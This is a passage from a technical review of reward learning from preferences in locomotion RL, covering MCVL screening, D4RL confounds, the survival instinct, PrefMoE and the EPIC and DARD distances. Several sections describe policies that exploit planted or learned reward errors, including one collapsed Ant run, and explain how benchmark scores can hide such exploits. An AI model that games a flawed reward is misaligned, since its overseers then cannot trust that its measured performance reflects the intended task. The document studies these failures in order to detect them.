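The three planted flaws were as follows. The last column gives average training times per run.

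| Body | What triggers the false bonus | Size of the bonus | Minutes without and with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | the arm's tip stays in a small region for 15 steps | 50 points, once | 75 / 135 |
| Ant | total contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | 68 / 206 |
| HalfCheetah | front tip below −0.23 m and forward speed above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero | 65 / 272 |

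The true reward excludes these bonuses. Over ten runs per task, agents with screening reached true returns comparable to those of agents trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Policies that stopped learning after the random phase did much worse, so MCVL had not just preserved the initial behaviour. Training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long. A full check requires 20,000 extra updates, so the method is practical only because most steps don't trigger one.

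These flaws are unusually easy to notice. Ant's bonus is worth at least 4,000 points in a single step and HalfCheetah's at least 230, while an ordinary step earns only a few. Random movement almost never triggers the bonuses, so the initial data contains almost no exploits. A reward learned from comparisons may instead be slightly wrong over a wide range of movements, with no sudden jump to trigger a check. The researchers acknowledge that MCVL can fail to block an exploit if its reward model already gives it a high reward.

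The accompanying guarantee depends on the same point. If the program's score for a policy is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting a step lowers the true return of the forecast policy by at most $2\varepsilon$. The program also never rejects a step that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. With exact physics and enough test episodes,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q,$$

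where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value network. For Ant and HalfCheetah, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $n$ is 1,000, so the first factor is almost exactly 100 and the second is close to zero. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.1, a single decision can cost at most about 20 points of discounted return. A cheetah running at speed 5 earns about 500, so this is a useful limit. But if the model overrates an inverted cheetah by 5 points per step, the limit becomes 1,000, which is twice what the upright run is worth.

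### A frozen reward model in Ant

To find out how much the screening contributed, the researchers removed it. They froze the reward model after the initial phase and trained the policy on its predictions, accepting every step. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three MuJoCo bodies. So screening was unnecessary for these bodies on average, because the reward model had already learned most of what mattered from random movement. The method failed in two gridworlds. In one, the agent was supposed to avoid a punishment cell even when no supervisor was present, and its true performance collapsed.

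The averages don't show that one of the ten Ant runs failed. In that run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, a neural network trained on the environment's own rewards rather than on people's choices. The policy's predicted return rose far above any return the ant could actually earn, while its true return collapsed. The paper does not describe the gait.

One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Milder failures were also slightly more common without screening. Three Ant runs without screening ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, compared with two with screening. For HalfCheetah, the numbers were three and one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The collapsed run had so little effect on Ant's average true return that the researchers found no significant difference, and they identified the exploit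 only by looking at the runs separately and comparing predicted with true return.

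## Do benchmark scores show that a learned reward is right?

A policy can score well on a locomotion benchmark even if the reward it trained on contained no information about locomotion. The rule for ending an episode or the choice of recorded behaviour can guide the policy instead. Someone who sees only the score may then wrongly attribute it to the learned reward.

### When a fall ends the episode

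Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the zero point of a learned reward. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $cT$ to the return of an episode of $T$ steps. When two policies' returns are compared, this term cancels only if their episodes are equally long.

Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and outputs the same number at every step. One Hopper stands still for all 1,000 steps, and another falls after 50, which ends its episode.

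| Reward at every step | Return for standing | Return for falling | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,000 | 50 | standing |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| −1 | −1,000 | −50 | falling |

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these three reward models, yet the models lead to opposite behaviour. With +1 per step, the Hopper learns to stay upright, although the reward model was never trained to penalise falling. Staying upright is enough to earn about 1,000 points on the benchmark. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't affect what the policy learns.

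Shifting the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as the 2017 method did, does not remove the problem. A Hopper whose movements rate below average would get a negative reward at every step, so it could improve its return by falling sooner.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the researchers replaced early endings with a penalty. This removes the effect of the constant, because a fallen Hopper then stays in the simulation as long as an upright one. In Atari games, they also hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, and they blacked out the score display because a network could have read the reward from it.

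### Recordings that need no reward

Many recent tests of learned rewards use D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. An algorithm attaches a reward to each recorded step and computes a policy from this data, so the policy never tries out its own movements during training. This is called offline reinforcement learning. For each body, D4RL has recordings from a random policy, a half-trained one ("medium") and an expert. "Medium-replay" contains the experience gathered while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert recordings.

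Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether these recordings can test a learned reward. They replaced the true reward at every step with either zero or the average reward of the whole dataset, so the rewards held no information about which movements were better. They then trained policies with four offline algorithms. The table gives average true returns over three runs for two of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). On the same scale, a random policy scores about 18 for Hopper and −286 for HalfCheetah.

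| Recordings | Algorithm | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | AWR | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium | CQL | 1,710 | 2,205 | 2,099 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | AWR | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 2,484 | 1,970 | 564 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | AWR | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | CQL | 5,547 | 5,130 | 5,037 |
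| HalfCheetah, random | AWR | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| HalfCheetah, random | CQL | 3,141 | −282 | −159 |

On the medium recordings, the true reward hardly helps, and for Hopper a constant reward sometimes does better. Matching the true reward's score there would therefore be weak evidence that a learned reward is right. The reward matters more on the random HalfCheetah recordings, at least with CQL, because the algorithm needs it to pick out the few useful movements. With AWR, even the true reward scores only 11 points, which hides most of this difference. So whether a dataset can test a reward also depends on the algorithm.

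AWR shows how a constant can still guide a policy. The algorithm imitates the recorded actions and gives each one the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the typical return from that state, and $\beta$ is a setting. If every reward is zero, every weight is 1 and AWR just copies the recordings. Now suppose every reward is +1, and two recordings pass through the same state. One Hopper stays up for another 200 steps and the other falls after 40. With $V = 120$ and $\beta = 100$, the weights are $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ and $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$, so the policy imitates the Hopper that stayed up about five times as strongly.

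Shin and colleagues' results fit this account. The average reward is positive for Hopper, and training AWR on it beat training on zero reward for all five sets of Hopper recordings. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, the average reward did better on three of five sets, about what chance would give. The effect is less clear with the other algorithms, for which the average reward did better in 9 of 15 Hopper comparisons.

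Scores relative to the true reward can also mislead. Shin and colleagues score policies trained on learned rewards on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the same algorithm, AWR, with the true reward gets 100. On the expert HalfCheetah recordings, one learned reward reached 176, but that is only about 1,040 points, because AWR with the true reward scored just 468. A different algorithm got over 11,000 points from the same recordings. On the random recordings, a reward learned from about 200 scripted comparisons reached 114, but this is weak evidence that it recovered the task, because a reward of zero reaches 80.

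Shin and colleagues responded by looking for tasks in which an uninformative reward clearly lowers performance. Of the ten Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets, only the random HalfCheetah recordings passed their threshold with AWR. They also built new tasks in which one set of recordings has to serve several goals. In one, the recordings show random pushes to a cart carrying a hinged pole. They trained one policy to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions, using the same recordings but different comparisons. The first policy balanced the pole for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. The other two spun it the right way for 128 and 190 steps, compared with about 72. A constant reward could not have produced three different behaviours from the same data, so the differences must have come from the learned reward.

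### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) went beyond uninformative constant rewards and used deliberately wrong ones. They trained policies on zero rewards, on random numbers between 0 and 1, and on the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward function rewards a Hopper for moving backwards and penalizes it for every step it stays healthy.

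The table shows CQL's scores, averaged over ten runs, on D4RL's standard scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. For Hopper and Walker2D, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls before training on a wrong reward, so they also trained on the true reward with the falls deleted.

| Recordings | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random numbers | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
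| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker2D, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 57.2 | no falls | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 75.2 | no falls | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On the medium Hopper recordings, the reversed reward did as well as the true one. On Walker2D, scores collapsed under every wrong reward, but they also collapsed under the true reward once the falls were removed, so the wrong rewards did not cause the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's value estimates become unstable without recorded endings.

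Two other algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, handled the deleted falls much better. The random Hopper recordings last only 22 steps on average before the body falls. ATAC policies trained on them with the true reward stayed up for 79 steps, or 567 with the falls deleted. They lasted 714 steps with a reward of zero and 959 with the reversed reward.

The explanation lies in how offline algorithms treat the unknown. They cannot try out a movement that the recordings lack, so they assume that it would turn out badly. ATAC, for instance, lets its value estimates sink to

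$$V_{\min} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min(-1,\, r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the data. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a lowest reward of −1, this limit is −200. Receiving −1 at every step for ever adds up to only −100. A Hopper that is charged for staying upright can therefore still prefer to stay upright, if leaving the recorded behaviour looks worse. Li and colleagues call this preference the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem: it maximises whatever reward it has been given, but only among policies that stay within the recorded behaviour.

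A policy that stays close to the recordings has a good gait only if there are few bad ways to stay close to them. In the medium Hopper recordings, a Hopper's score is nearly proportional to how long it stays up, so any policy that avoids running off the end of a recording will do fairly well. The medium-replay recordings contain many different ways of staying up, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. HalfCheetah has no falls to avoid, and policies trained with most wrong rewards only reproduced the recorded behaviour. Its medium-expert recordings mix medium and expert running, so the reward can affect which one the policy learns. With the reversed reward, the score fell to 42.4, about what the medium recordings alone produce.

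The algorithms trained on wrong rewards did get some help. Deleting the falls from theData already steers an algorithm away from those states, much as ending an episode early does. The researchers also chose settings separately for each dataset and reward by looking at the true score, which someone without the true reward could not do. Neither form of help restores the information missing from the reward, so a good score on such recordings still does not require a good reward. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well, to see how much of its score comes from the data.

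This caution also limits reward hacking. If a learned reward overrates running upside down, but the recorded data contains no upside-down cheetah, an offline algorithm tends to avoid that gait. The same reward could fail badly with a policy that is free to explore, and the offline score would not reveal the problem.

### Beating the true reward

Among the Walker2D recordings, the learned reward in *PrefMoE* beat the true one on the medium-expert set. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 108.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five runs. *PrefMoE* suggests that such reward models may capture something the hand-written formula misses.

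Li and colleagues' experiments, which used the same recordings and offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), give a reason for doubt. After they deleted the falls, policies trained on the true reward stayed upright for 334 steps on average, while policies trained with the same settings on a reward of zero lasted 989. A reward of zero contains no information about behaviour, so its advantage must come from the training process. This doesn't explain the 108.4, because *PrefMoE* did not report deleting falls and steps upright are not the same as a score. But it shows that a reward can beat the true one on these recordings without being more accurate.

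The learned reward's zero point could also contribute to the advantage. A Walker2D episode ends with a fall, so adding a positive constant to the reward at every step strengthens the incentive to stay up, but the comparisons did not determine that constant. Retraining after adding or subtracting a constant would show how much of the advantage depends on the zero point. CQL had already scored 109.3 on these recordings with the true reward, so there was also little room for improvement.

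The result can show that using this learned reward did not harm IQL's performance when it trained on these recordings. It doesn't show how the reward model would rate a gait missing from the recordings. Because the score comes from the benchmark's formula, it also doesn't measure whether the walk looks right to the people who made the comparisons.

*PrefMoE*'s comparisons between reward models are more informative, since the recordings and the algorithm stay the same and only the learned reward changes.

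| Recordings | Reward model that scores single steps | *PrefMoE* |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27.5 | 85.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 69.9 | 83.7 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 96.4 | 108.4 |

The 58-point gap for Hopper must come from the learned rewards, and it arises on varied recordings, where the choice of reward matters most. The HalfCheetah scores are harder to judge without a control. With a reward of zero, CQL scored 81.2 on the medium-expert recordings, close to *PrefMoE*'s 83.7, and 34.2 on the medium-replay recordings, close to the single-step model's 35.0. These are only rough comparisons because the algorithms differ, but they show why the same table should include a score for IQL with zero reward.

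### Scripted teachers and people

A test with a scripted teacher shows whether a method can recover a known formula from comparisons, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the formula itself, as the one-legged Walker showed.

*B-Pref* made scripted teachers less perfect. Its general teacher prefers the first of two clips of $H$ steps with probability

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}.$$

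A small $\beta$ makes the teacher's answers more random. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$ in a 50-step clip, the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last, so a stumble at the start hardly affects the answer. The teacher can also give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, declare a tie when two clips are close, or skip a pair when both are poor.

All of these teachers base their judgments on the true reward $r$, though they apply it imperfectly. People, however, may prefer a different gait from the one $r$ favors. The people in Bakshi and Bose's experiments often disagreed with the benchmark's ranking, and some of that disagreement may reflect different standards rather than mistakes.

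In the 2017 Atari experiments, human answers often worked only about as well as a set of scripted answers that was 40% smaller. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* suggests three possible causes: raters made errors, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and answers came in at an uneven rate, which concentrated them on a narrow range of behaviour.

Larger collections of human comparisons now exist. Uni-RLHF (2024) is a platform for gathering them from many people, and *PrefMoE* used its labels from 100 annotators for the D4RL bodies. Annotators can disagree about the same pair of clips, and one person can answer the same question differently on another day. *PrefMoE* handles this with four scoring networks and another network that weights them for each clip.

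Collecting more answers can correct for random error, but not for disagreement between people. If 60% of annotators prefer a fast, leaning walk to a slower upright one and 40% prefer the reverse, the best-fitting single reward model scores the leaning clip higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. The result for this pair would be the same if all annotators cared only about speed but answered wrongly 40% of the time. More answers would reveal what everyone wants if the 40% were errors, but if people disagreed, more answers would only measure the size of the majority, and the policy would learn to lean.

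*PrefMoE* tested both kinds of noise on six sets of locomotion recordings. To imitate random error, the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels that were not ties. The PrefMoE model kept 88% of its average score, while a similar model with one scoring network kept 74%, falling from 77.4 to 57.0. To vary disagreement, the researchers drew the same number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. The two models did about equally well with 10 annotators, but the PrefMoE model was clearly ahead with 100.

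These results support the idea that a single network handles conflicting standards poorly. But if a score barely falls when many labels are wrong, the reward model may have filtered out the errors, or the recordings may have made the labels unimportant. For example, a policy trained on a reward of zero would keep 100% of its score however many labels the researchers flipped. The other model's 20-point drop shows that labels do matter in this set-up, but it doesn't show how much of *PrefMoE*'s 88% depends on them.

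### Measuring the reward directly

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare it with the learned reward without using a policy. Two rewards can have very different values and still favour the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other would not work. One may be twice the other, or higher by a constant. They may also differ by a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which rewards the agent for moving to states with a higher value of some function $\Phi$ and penalises it for moving back.

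EPIC, the distance used in the Feeding experiments described earlier, first removes these differences. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, it replaces the reward $R$ by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. Any shaping term cancels in this expression, and so does any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of steps, which removes differences of scale, and converts it to a distance:

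$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The choice of steps can determine the result. In the earlier cheetah example, the true reward is speed, minus 5 when the cheetah is upside down, and the learned reward is speed alone. Suppose that upright states have speeds of 3 and 5 equally often, and inverted states have a speed of 6. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the distance depends only on how they correlate over the chosen states.

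| Share of inverted states | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 50% | −0.49 | 0.86 |

The learned reward is the same in every row, and it looks perfect when measured on upright recordings. A more useful test set would include the states reached by a new policy trained on the learned reward, since those are the states where an error does harm. In Feeding, the choice of test set determined whether noisy or perfect answers seemed to give the better reward.

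EPIC also has trouble in physics simulations because it draws $S'$ independently of the current state. The transitions it evaluates can therefore be physically impossible, such as a cheetah jumping from one recorded position to another in a single step. If the reward is the distance covered divided by the duration of the step, a jump of one metre in 0.05 seconds counts as a speed of 20 metres per second. A learned reward model has not been trained on such jumps, so its output for them may be meaningless.

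A later measure, the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), replaces the impossible jumps with steps that the body could take:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that follows $s$ after a random action, and $S''$ is one that follows $s'$. Shaping terms still cancel. The calculation needs a model of the physics. MuJoCo provides one, and using a learned model instead would add errors. The final correlation still depends on the chosen steps, so DARD would also give the cheetah's reward a distance of zero on recordings where the cheetah is upright.

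Neither distance changes when a constant is added to the reward, but that constant matters when a fall ends the episode. For example, the distance between "speed plus 1" and "speed minus 10" is zero. A Hopper that moves at 3 metres per second gains 4 points per step under the first reward and loses 7 under the second, so under the second it does best to fall over at once.
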